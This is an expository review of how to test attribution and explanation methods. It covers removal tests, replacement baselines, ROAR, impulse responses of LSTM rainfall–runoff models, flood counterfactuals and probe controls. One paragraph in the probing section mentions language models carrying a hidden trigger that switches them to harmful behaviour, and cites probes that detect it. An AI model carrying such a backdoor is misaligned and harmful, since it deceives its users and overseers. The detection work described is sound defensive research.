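Deletion gives the second and third rankings the same score, although only the third puts an irrelevant input first. Insertion does not distinguish the first ranking from the second, because one storm is enough. Using both scores detects both mistakes.

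If removing an input doesn't change a model's output, that is poor evidence that the model ignores the input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about features inside a network, where an effect may be spread over many features that each change too little to detect.

*Navigating Disagreement* gives an example in which a different explanation scores best on each of three measures. Its model has four inputs and an output of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. But inputs 1 and 2 alone give an output of 1, while inputs 3 and 4 alone give 6.

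| Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Error in predicting single removals | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The error is the mean squared difference between the scores and the actual falls in output, and bold marks the best value in each column. The first explanation's scores exactly match the falls from single removals, but it ranks last on the other two measures. A forecaster needs the first column of results to learn which failed rain gauge would most affect a forecast, and sufficiency to learn which two gauges could support the forecast alone.

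Some measures favour certain methods by construction. For example, Sarpong and Commey point out that complete methods automatically pass a test of whether the scores add up to the change in output. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) finds that tests on language models can also be unfair because they can remove different amounts of information for methods whose scores are distributed differently. It proposes correcting for the expected loss of information.

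### Choosing a replacement

A network needs a number in every position, so removing an input usually means replacing it with something else. Common choices are zero, an average, random noise and a value sampled from other data. The choice can change which input seems more important, even in a linear model. Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 5)$. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5, so $x_2$ seems more important, which agrees with input times gradient. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes the output by an average of 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ seems more important, which agrees with the gradient.

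Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this for linear models. When inputs are replaced with zeros, the best methods on the deletion test include input times gradient and integrated gradients. The best methods are the gradient and SmoothGrad when uniform noise is added to the inputs instead, though this is an unusual form of removal because the original value is still part of the sum. They also ranked more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, using 11 replacements, and found that the deletion ranking depended strongly on the replacement.

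None of the replacements they tested was neutral for the network either. When they replaced a whole photograph, the network still confidently predicted a class in most cases. River models have a similar problem, since neither zero nor average rainfall marks the value as unknown.

The breast scan study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared ways of removing image patches from the input to a transformer that classified 116 test scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The researchers removed patches in ranked order, in steps of 5 percent, and measured the area under the model's confidence curve. They replaced patches with a very dark value, a very bright value or the lowest intensity in the scan, or blocked attention to them so that they dropped out of the computation. The table gives some of the deletion scores, where lower is better.

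| Ranking | Very dark | Very bright | Lowest in scan | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| GradCAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM (a variant of GradCAM) | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With very dark patches, GradCAM beat a random ranking by only 0.008, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention blocked, GradCAM beat random by 0.176. The dark value was far outside the range of the test scans, so it probably disrupted the network wherever it appeared. The study also emphasizes that the leading method changed with the replacement, but that evidence is weaker because the 95 percent confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap in every column. The study also gives two scores, 0.412 and 0.445,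 for what seems to be the same test of another method, a difference larger than any gap between the top two.

The researchers prefer blocking attention because blocked patches contribute nothing to the computation and the rest of the scan keeps its original values. They also prefer it because it separates the methods more clearly, but this is a weaker reason, since a network's erratic response to strange inputs could also separate methods without the test being valid. Blocking attention cannot be used on a plain LSTM.

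The comparison also depends on whether a heatmap explains one class or all of them. Unlike attention rollout, GradCAM gives a separate map for each class. When the researchers averaged GradCAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than ordinary rollout's 0.413. They also switched to the gradients' absolute values, so losing class information may not explain the whole increase. But a benchmark that compares rollout with ordinary GradCAM still partly measures whether a method's maps are specific to a class.

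### Inputs unlike the training data

If a researcher sets humidity to its minimum on a day of heavy rain, the network receives weather that no station has recorded. Its response to an input outside its training distribution may be arbitrary, so a large change in predicted flow could come from the unrealistic weather rather than the loss of humidity information.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained an image network that classified 76.68 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

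Insertion is especially prone to this problem because it starts from a blank input. Picard and colleagues found that about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion's ranking of methods hardly changed with the replacement, which had made it look like the more reliable test. Picard and colleagues attribute this stability to the unfamiliar starting image, which favours whichever method most quickly produces images like those in the training data.

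The standard replacements that removed more information also produced stranger images. A generative model can fill the gap with something realistic, but it may put back what the test was supposed to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test removes the snow, the generative model uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow. Similarly, a weather generator that filled in missing rain from the day's humidity and cloud would tend to restore the rain, so the prediction would barely change even if the network depended on rainfall.

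Picard and colleagues instead constructed a blank image for each network, adjusting the pixels until the final layer received values near zero. This gave a better compromise between removing information and keeping images familiar, though they tested it only on image networks.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar inputs. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the pixels ranked most important in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. They trained five networks for each setting. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall sharply. Rankings from gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings, and often did worse. Two methods that average the squared gradients or take the variance of the gradients over noisy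 copies of an image did far better than random.

ROAR tests what a new network can learn from the remaining inputs, but the explanation was about the original network. For example, a river model might use day length to infer the season. A new model trained without day length could infer the season from temperature and predict just as well. Day length would then appear unimportant under ROAR, even though the original model relied on it.

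Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has this problem. They generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which contained signal. All 16 also contained a shared noise about ten times as strong as the signal. A ranking that put the 12 signal-free inputs first looked fairly good without retraining, because accuracy fell quickly as they were removed. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone, and Hooker and colleagues concluded that ROAR had correctly identified a bad ranking. But a linear model trained on all 16 inputs can use those 12 to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. Removing them should reduce that model's accuracy, so an explanation that gave them high scores would be at least partly faithful. A model retrained without them can learn to cancel the noise using the four informative inputs alone.

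Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a heatmap can gain a better ROAR score while losing all its information about the model. In their example, the inputs are two independent coin flips and the label is the first flip. Suppose a badly trained network uses only the second flip. A faithful heatmap marks that flip, and a new network trained without it can still predict every label. Another heatmap marks the first flip whatever the network does. It gets the better score because a new network trained without the first flip can only guess.

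They found a related bias in image benchmarks. On photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 71 percent accuracy with a random half of the pixels removed, but only 28 percent with one random block of the same area removed. Neither removal used any information about a network. Scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels that show much the same thing, while a block can hide the whole bird. Smoothing a heatmap makes the removed regions more like blocks. One simple smoothing filter improved the average ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons and another did so in 76, though many of the gains were small.

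ROAD (remove and debias) is an alternative that needs less computation and fills gaps with noisy estimates from a linear formula. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of vision systems for vehicles, prefers it because it avoids both retraining and unfamiliar inputs. Yet the same filters improved ROAD scores in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons. Weather records would probably produce a similar bias, since a missing day's temperature is easy to guess from the days on either side. A heatmap that spread its scores over neighbouring days could then do better than one that correctly picked out single days.

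### Removal scores on time series

Tests on time series raise a further problem, because a replacement may resemble one of the classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, used a degradation score that compares two orders of removal:

$$
\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(p_k^{\text{low}} - p_k^{\text{high}}\right)
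$$

Here $p_k^{\text{high}}$ is the probability of the original class after $k$ steps of removing times from the top of the ranking, and $p_k^{\text{low}}$ is the probability after $k$ steps from the bottom. A positive score means that removing the top-ranked times lowered the probability more than removing the bottom-ranked ones.

On four public datasets, the score was often much higher for some classes than for others, especially with the replacements that worked best overall. The best replacement also differed between two networks trained on the same data. Baer and colleagues suspect that networks learn to associate certain replacement values with a class. If a network associates flat stretches with class A, flattening part of a class A recording will strengthen the prediction, however good the heatmap is. Averaging across classes can hide this, since scores of 1 for one class and 0 for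 the other average to a fairly good 0.5.

Baer and colleagues followed this with artificial data in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025). Each series had 150 time steps of noise plus one pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, which was taller or longer in one class than in the other. They knew where the pattern was, so they could also check whether the heatmaps highlighted it. Heatmaps did better on this check for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, but had better degradation scores for the other class in six of eight. Across individual series, the average correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

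This conflict does not show that the removal test was wrong. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a network might recognise a raised section by its edges alone. In the datasets where length distinguished the classes, they also removed 60 time steps from one class and 30 from the other, which makes the degradation scores harder to compare. Removal scores can also conflict with one another. In *TimeREISE* (2022), the noisy, spiky maps from gradient methods suited insertion better than deletion.

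### Settling the design in advance

With this many choices, a researcher can usually find a version of the test that favours a preferred method, so it makes sense to settle the design before computing any scores. Suppose a heatmap for an LSTM marks two weeks in April as decisive for its prediction of a flood in May. The researcher should decide in advance whether to test that the prediction needed those weeks or that those weeks were enough by themselves, and should measure the change in the predicted peak.

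Removing whole blocks of days is better than removing single days, because neighbouring days carry much of the same information. Variables that have to agree, such as rain and humidity, should change together. One option is to replace a two-week block with the same two weeks from other years. Each day's weather is then realistic, though the transitions at either end of the block may not be. A copied block may also contain a storm of its own, so the test needs many donor years. Repeating the test with a second replacement method, also chosen beforehand, would show how much the result depends on the first.

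Random blocks used for comparison should have the same length as the marked block. Simple rules that ignore the network, such as choosing the wettest or most recent two weeks, make a harder comparison. If the heatmap does no better than the wettest two weeks, rainfall records alone would have been enough to choose a block that good. Blocks should also be removed in pairs, because removing one may have little effect if another carries the same information. A year divided into 26 blocks has only 325 pairs to test.

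The plan should also set the number of forecasts. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*, results from a single draw of 20 from a pool of 116 varied too much to support a claim of faithfulness. Floods and low flows need separate results, because replacing rain with zeros may disrupt a flood forecast but reinforce a forecast of low flow. The plan should also state what would count against the heatmap, for instance a change in the predicted peak smaller than the change from one in twenty random blocks.

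## How river-flow models respond to altered weather inputs

A researcher who can rerun a river-flow model can find out how it responds to rain without a heatmap, by changing the rainfall input and subtracting the old prediction from the new one. The difference is faithful for that particular change because it is the model's actual response. Hydrologists also know roughly how a river should respond, so the same experiment can show whether the model responds realistically.

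### Impulse responses in 672 catchments

In *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026) studied an LSTM in 672 North American catchments where it predicted river flow well. They extracted *impulse response functions*, which describe how the LSTM's simulated flow responds over the following days to an isolated pulse of one input. The inputs were precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (PET), the amount of water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited.

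In its simplest form, an impulse response compares two runs:

$$
r_k(t) = \frac{Q_{t+k}(x + \delta e_t) - Q_{t+k}(x)}{\delta}
$$

Here $x$ is the original weather record, $e_t$ marks one variable on day $t$, $\delta$ is the size of the pulse and $Q_{t+k}$ is the simulated flow $k$ days later. Suppose 10 mm of extra rain on 1 May raises the flow by 2 mm the next day and by 1 mm the day after, with flow expressed as a depth of water over the whole catchment. The response is 0.2 at a lag of one day and 0.1 at two days. Bayati and colleagues allow the response to vary with time and with the size of the pulse, so it can capture a model in which the same rain produces more flow when the soil is wet.

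In over 70 percent of the rain-dominated catchments, a short rise in temperature coincided with higher simulated flow, even without rain. Changes also moved through the simulated catchment faster. Where there is no snow to melt, warmth should dry the land and, if anything, lower river flow. In snow-dominated catchments, the LSTM often used potential evapotranspiration (PET) as a proxy for the drivers of snowmelt, although evaporation removes water from a catchment.

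The 70 percent figure is a share of catchments and does not measure how much flow rose. A rain-dominated catchment may also get some snow, and a warm January day that melts it should raise the river. The same response in July would be much harder to justify. The impulse responses vary with time, so they can distinguish these cases.

Bayati and colleagues study what they call functional realism, or how closely a model's internal functioning matches defensible mechanisms of streamflow. Impulse responses test this only indirectly, because many different internal computations could produce a correct response.

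### Why warmth might raise the simulated flow

Bayati and colleagues discuss four plausible causes. One is seasonal confounding. If summer storms raise a river's flow, temperature helps to predict the flow without causing it. Another is training on different kinds of catchment together. Suppose one degree of warming raises flow by 2 units in snowy catchments and lowers it by 0.5 in rainy ones. A model with a single temperature response, trained on equal numbers of both, would learn a rise of about 0.75, which is the wrong direction for the rainy catchments. An LSTM can learn different responses for different catchments, but may not separate them fully.

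They also suggest two other possible causes. One is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to settle on an easy cue that predicts well. The other is missing inputs or processes. For example, sunlight melts snow and also raises PET, so a network that receives PET but not sunlight could reasonably infer sunlight from PET. Its forecasts might improve, but its response to a change in PET alone would look physically absurd.

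The proposed remedies address these causes by handling the inputs differently, accounting for catchment type in training, and adjusting the model itself. Each cause also suggests an experiment. For example, if mixing causes the spurious response to warmth, an LSTM trained only on rainy catchments should not show it.

In some earlier evidence, by contrast, more varied training data seems to have reduced a similar error. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, describe their 2022 experiment with an LSTM trained on 15 Californian catchments. Under warming with unchanged precipitation, it often predicted more annual flow. A model trained on 531 catchments across the United States did so less often. These results concern annual totals under lasting warmth, however, not the response to one warm spell.

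### Changing temperature without changing evaporation

Warm weather usually brings higher PET, so a pulse of temperature alone may give the LSTM an input unlike its training data. For example, let $T$ be temperature and $E$ be PET, both in standardised units, and suppose they are always equal in the training record. If flow changes by $-E$, a model that computes $T - 2E$ fits the record just as well but wrongly predicts that flow increases when $T$ alone rises.

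| Change to the inputs | Change in flow, $-E$ | Change in flow, $T - 2E$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise by 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Temperature alone rises by 1 | 0 | +1 |
| PET alone rises by 1 | −1 | −2 |

In the model in the last column, flow would rise when only temperature rises, as Bayati and colleagues found. But its ordinary forecasts would be perfect, because its two wrong responses cancel whenever temperature and PET move together. A wrong impulse response therefore does not show that the error affects everyday predictions.

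Real temperature and PET are not perfectly correlated. If their correlation were 0.95, the two models' predictions would differ by $T - E$, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-0.95)} \approx 0.32$, and training would somewhat favour the right model. Wi and Steinschneider note that the correlation is strong over the seasons but considerably weaker over shorter periods, so daily records contain some information about the separate effects. A warm day with ordinary PET is possible, for instance under thick cloud. A short, moderate pulse of temperature is therefore an unusual input, but less unusual than a photograph with most of its pixels missing.

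The best test would be to run three pulses in each catchment: temperature alone, PET alone, and temperature with PET recalculated to match. If the combined pulse still raised flow on dry summer days, the LSTM would be making the error on the kind of weather it regularly receives as input. If the combined response were sensible, the problem would be confined to how the network divides one effect between two inputs. That would still matter for heatmaps, because a faithful heatmap would show temperature raising the flow.

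### Four degrees of warming

Even if the errors cancel in today's weather, they may not in a warmer climate. Wi and Steinschneider tested this in 212 catchments around the Great Lakes. They raised every historical temperature by 4 °C, recalculated potential evapotranspiration, left precipitation unchanged and compared the new simulated flows with the original ones.

Two common methods of calculating potential evapotranspiration (PET) are the Hamon method, which uses temperature, and the Priestley–Taylor method, which also uses the energy available at the surface. Both work well enough for river models on historical data, because warm seasons are also sunny. Under warming, though, temperature can rise much more than the available energy, and temperature-based methods then overestimate evaporation. A model that has learned the effect of PET should predict less water loss when given the smaller,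 energy-based values.

Three conventional river models behaved this way. Their median predicted loss of long-term flow was 17 to 25 percent with temperature-based PET and 6 to 9 percent with energy-based PET. The LSTM predicted a 20 percent loss with energy-based PET. Wi and Steinschneider conclude that it had learned the historical link between temperature and water loss and applied it to a climate where it no longer holds. Before the warming, the LSTM had predicted flow substantially better than the conventional models.

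Nobody has observed these rivers under 4 °C of warming, so the argument depends on the conventional models and the energy-based method being roughly right. The altered weather also differs from the training data, because temperature rises without the extra sunlight that normally goes with it. The test is still fair for climate projection, because anyone using the model for that purpose will give it such inputs.

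One model can produce both these results and those of Bayati and colleagues, who found that warmth raised the simulated flow. Suppose a warm day raises flow by 0.3 units the next day and then lowers it by 0.02 units on each of the following 40 days, for a total loss of 0.5 units. A short pulse of warmth would show the initial rise, but years of warming would lower flow because the later losses outweigh that rise.

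Wi and Steinschneider also tested physical constraints. A mass-conserving LSTM, which cannot release more water than has fallen as precipitation, remained relatively insensitive to the PET method. Conserving mass does not ensure that a model removes water through the right process. A version that also built in the link between PET and evaporation reproduced the difference between the two methods. *Physics-Informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events* (2026) offers the related hypothesis that the water balance in a trainable version of HBV, a conventional river model, helps it underestimate peaks less than an LSTM does.

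Training on more catchments did not remove the excessive losses. A national LSTM, which used no PET, predicted 25 percent less flow under warming. Its predictions were more stable when Wi and Steinschneider changed many inputs together, which suggests that changing inputs separately can exaggerate a fault.

### Comparing the model with the river's own record

It is also possible to compare responses without inventing any weather. Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, estimates impulse responses from measured flow and from an LSTM's simulated flow, and compares the two. The older tool for this is the unit hydrograph, a set of numbers $\beta_k$ such that

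$$
Q_t = \sum_k \beta_k P_{t-k}
$$

where $P_{t-k}$ is the rain that fell $k$ days earlier. Kirchner's responses can also change with the intensity of the rain and the wetness of the catchment. A model might match the recorded flow well overall while reacting too slowly to intense rain on wet ground, and this comparison could reveal it. Kirchner makes the same complaint about conventional models, whose developers also train and test them almost entirely on how closely they fit recorded flow.

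The comparison uses weather that occurred, so it avoids the problem of strange inputs, but the weather variables in the record are correlated. If warm, humid air arrives with most storms, the estimates for both the river and the model may mix the effects of the air with those of the rain. The two estimates could then agree even if the model would respond wrongly to a change in either one alone. Altering the inputs can separate these effects but may create unrealistic weather, so a fault that appears with both methods is more likely to be real.

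### Small errors in every input

Weather data contain errors, and someone could tamper with the sensors at a dam. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) measures how much damage small, deliberately chosen errors can do to an LSTM and to HBV in 1,347 German catchments. It shifts precipitation, temperature and PET on every day by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction increases the model's error:

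$$
x_\varepsilon = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J\big)
$$

where $J$ is the mean squared error of the predicted flow. Any negative precipitation or PET becomes zero. The main experiment uses $\varepsilon = 0.2$, or 0.2 mm of precipitation a day, which is well below the typical error of 1 to 2 mm in the rainfall data. The table shows the effect on KGE, the score on which a perfect model gets 1.

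| Model | Median KGE before | Median KGE after | Median drop per catchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.833 | 0.728 | 0.082 |
| HBV | 0.681 | 0.517 | 0.156 |

Corrupted inputs rarely caused complete failures. The LSTM was more robust than HBV, and its median score with corrupted inputs was still higher than HBV's with clean ones. HBV started from a lower score, but it also lost more in catchments where the two models had started with similar scores.

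A smaller reaction is not necessarily more realistic, however. If the shift added 0.2 mm every day, it would add 73 mm of rain over a year. HBV has to account for that extra water, but an ordinary LSTM does not, so HBV's greater sensitivity might be partly correct. An LSTM that raised flow smoothly and slightly on every warm day would look robust even though it was responding in the wrong direction.

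The study also found that predictions changed almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$. In one catchment, a straight line fitted to each day's predicted flow had a median $R^2$ above 0.99 for both models, for values of $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5. That is encouraging for explanations that use gradients, since a gradient predicts the effect of a change well only where the response is nearly linear. But a change of half a millimetre of rain is much smaller than the difference between an ordinary day and a flood, so the result doesn't show whether the response stays nearly linear over changes that large.

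### How much more rain would cause high water

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations*, examined changes large enough to matter to a flood forecaster. Compound floods have several causes at once, such as heavy rain on land and a storm surge that stops drains from emptying into the sea. The models predict water levels from past levels and a stated future course of rain, surge and tide. For each forecast, Zheng and colleagues looked for the least extra rain that would lift the predicted peak to a high-water threshold:

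$$
A^* = \min\{A : \text{peak}(A) \ge u\}
$$

where $A$ is the depth of added rain and $u$ is the threshold. In the canals of Miami-Dade County in Florida, they found the answer by running each model with 41 amounts from 0 to 80.7 mm. The search is thorough but covers only one storm shape, with the same depth of rain at every gauge.

They could then compare quicker explanations with the model's prediction. One shortcut is to add a little rain, measure the rise in the predicted peak and extend the trend in a straight line. If 8 mm raises the peak by 1 cm, the line implies a rise of about 10 cm for 80 mm. For a canal 30 cm below the threshold, the shortcut would indicate no danger, even if the model predicted a jump of 35 cm once the added rain passed 60 mm.

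Zheng and colleagues compared four types of model. One is a graph neural network, which passes information between connected gauges and contains no physical equations. Another is a hybrid of a transformer and a physical component. The other two update a water balance step by step, one with a small learned correction and one without. The table shows the share of threshold crossings that the straight line missed, and how often integrated gradients agreed with the search about whether rain or surge would reach the threshold more easily. The last row shows how often always answering "rain" would have been correct.

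| | Graph network | Hybrid | Water balance with correction | Water balance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings missed by the straight line | 92% | 56% | 53% | 33% |
| Integrated gradients agreed | 92% | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answering "rain" | 94% | 77% | 100% | 100% |

The straight line failed to explain the model, regardless of how the canals would have responded. It was least accurate for the graph network, whose response to rain was far from linear. Integrated gradients did much better than the straight line, but the last row shows that it did no better than giving the same answer every time. For the graph network and the hybrid, integrated gradients was wrong every time surge was the easier way to reach the threshold at these stations.

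Integrated gradients may still have described the forecasts correctly in another sense. It gave past water levels the largest total score in more than 99 percent of cases, and recent levels are a good guide to the next two days. The total also favours groups with many inputs, because Zheng and colleagues added up the absolute values of the scores. Either way, a forecaster cannot use a score for last week's water level to work out how much more rain would be dangerous.

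In another test, an algorithm could alter any input until the prediction crossed the threshold. It always succeeded at the rain-affected stations, but nearly every solution included negative rain. For the graph network, 89 percent of the total change was to past water levels. These solutions are faithful to the model, which does predict high water from those inputs, but no storm could produce such inputs.

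### The same storm with and without extra rain

Nobody can observe a real flood again with another 25 mm of rain, so Zheng and colleagues trained the four models on storms in a simulated coastal drainage network. They ran the simulator and each model twice from the same starting conditions, changing only the rain or the sea level at the outlet between runs. The ratios below divide the model's change in peak level by the simulator's, so 1 is ideal. NSE measures accuracy when the models receive the future rain and sea level that occurred in the simulation.

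| | Graph network | Hybrid | Water balance with correction | Water balance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSE | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Median response to 25.4 mm more rain | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Median response to a sea level 30 cm higher | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The graph network and the hybrid were almost equally accurate, but the graph network's predicted peak fell in about a fifth of the cases where extra rain raised the simulated peak. The hybrid made this mistake a tenth as often. The water balance without a correction made the least accurate forecasts, but its typical response to rain was closer to the simulator's than the graph network's was.

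All four models essentially missed the effect of the higher sea, which in the simulator backs water up into the drains. The rise in sea level was above the 99th percentile of the training data in 91 percent of the test storms, but it never exceeded the largest rise in training. The graph network passes information only a few links inland, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The physical equations built into the water-balance models could carry the signal to nearly every affected point, yet those models still responded only next to the outlet.

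Observed floods could not have exposed these faults reliably. Zheng and colleagues tried a check that replaces the forecast rain with the rain that fell, and compares the change in the prediction, $\Delta$, with the observed peak. The slope of that comparison is

$$
\beta = 1 + \frac{\text{Cov}(\Delta, e)}{\text{Var}(\Delta)}
$$

where $e$ is the model's remaining error. A slope of 1 looks ideal, but means only that the error is uncorrelated with the predicted change. On the simulated network, a lenient version of the check even passed the hybrid after the researchers had reversed the changes in its inputs. For real canals, they therefore classify explanations of what rain or surge does as not checkable. The simulator has limits of its own, since it represents an artificial network and not Miami-Dade.

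### Old methods under a new name

Maier, Taghikhah and colleagues (2024), in *How much X is in XAI*, argue that much explainable AI in hydrology closely resembles older ways of examining models, such as sensitivity analysis and break-even analysis, which finds the point at which a decision would change. The experiments in this section support their argument. An impulse response is a sensitivity analysis spread over time, and the minimum rain needed to reach a threshold is a break-even point. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* says its method differs because it looks for the worst case instead of a typical one, but that method also changes the inputs and records the flow.

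Maier and colleagues also see little value in explaining relationships that do not reflect hydrological processes. They want researchers to focus on building models that capture those processes reliably, and they blame the pursuit of accuracy for models with thousands or millions of poorly determined parameters. This is a sound warning against inferring hydrological processes from a heatmap. But researchers can't correct a relationship until they know it is wrong, and accuracy scores had not revealed the problem in the LSTMs around the Great Lakes or in the drainage models.

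Zheng and colleagues had only three causes to consider, so they could compute exact Shapley values from eight runs of each model. The values for surge were close to zero. They accurately described the models, which barely responded to the sea, but not the simulated network. An engineer who knew that high water at the outlet blocks the drains could use this faithful explanation to conclude that the models were unfit for planning against a storm surge.

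## Probes and interventions on a model's internal states

Rerunning a river-flow model with altered weather shows how its predictions change, but not how the network computes them. The network might keep a running total of the snow on the ground, or it might predict similar flows from the date and the past month's temperatures. To find out which, researchers train probes on the network's internal states or change those states while the model runs.

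### Training and scoring a probe

To build a linear probe for snow, a researcher runs the trained network on many days of weather, saves the internal vector $h$ for each day and pairs it with the measured snow $s$. The network itself stays fixed. The probe is the formula

$$
\hat s = w^\top h + b
$$

and training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the squared error. The researcher then scores the probe on days that played no part in its training. For categories, such as parts of speech, the probe has one formula per category, and softmax turns the results into probabilities.

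A high probe score shows only that a linear formula can extract the information, not that the network uses it. Suppose the state is $h = (s, T)$, where $s$ is the snow value and $T$ is the temperature, and the output is $y = 3T$. A probe with $w = (1, 0)$ recovers $s$ exactly. On a day when $s = 40$ and $T = 2$, the output is 6, and setting $s$ to 0 leaves it at 6.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's internal state can hold information left over from earlier processing. They also warn that a low probe score doesn't show that a property is absent, since the network may store it in a form too complicated for the probe.

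For some purposes, such as detecting harmful behaviour, a probe can work well even if the network never uses the direction that the probe found. The survey describes 2024 work in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used linear probes to detect when a hidden trigger had switched a language model to harmful behaviour. The probes reached an AUROC above 99 percent, which means that the chance of a probe scoring a random positive case above a random negative one was more than 99 percent.

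### Controls for probes

A probe with enough parameters can also learn the answers by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, for parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

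| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points over the linear one on the real task, but memorised random labels far better. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer reliably improved selectivity, but dropout, the usual way to keep probes simple, did not. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes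 the word easier to identify.

The control has a weakness: accuracy on the control task depends partly on the network, because a probe that can identify the word from the state can learn its random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a probe that reached 74.48 percent accuracy on random labels. The selectivity measure would have ranked it as the least selective probe in the study, although another test had indicated the opposite.

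For a continuous quantity such as snow, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) offers a similar score:

$$
\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real values}}{\text{error on shuffled values}}
$$

If a probe's average error is 10 mm for real snow values and 40 mm for shuffled ones, the score is 0.75. But shuffling across the whole year is a lenient control, because a probe that recovered only the season would still score well.

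*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in language models. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the study shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. The equivalent control for a river model would shuffle snow values among different years on the same date, to test whether a probe detects more than the time of year.

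Two further comparisons help show what training contributed. The first applies the same probe to an untrained network of the same design, because an LSTM with random weights still mixes recent weather into its memory, and a probe may extract a good deal from it. The second applies the probe directly to the raw inputs. A linear probe on daily weather cannot express the rule that precipitation adds to the snow only when it is cold. If a linear probe on the trained state does much better than it does in both comparisons, training probably produced something close to a snow total.

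The probe's capacity still matters. *Pareto Probing* (2020) shows that researchers can game accuracy or simplicity if they report only one of them, and recommends treating probing as a trade-off between the two. Barez and colleagues prefer simple probes unless there is good reason to use a complex one.

### Information that the task did not need

Even a well-controlled probe can recover information that was useless in training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every sentence's main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed for tense in these networks and in others trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Guessing would score 50 percent.

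For one LSTM design, the probe scored 82.8 percent when tense had been constant in training and 82.9 percent when it had varied. The results were similar for other designs, and when the probe tested for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors, the tense scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent, still above chance and almost equal.

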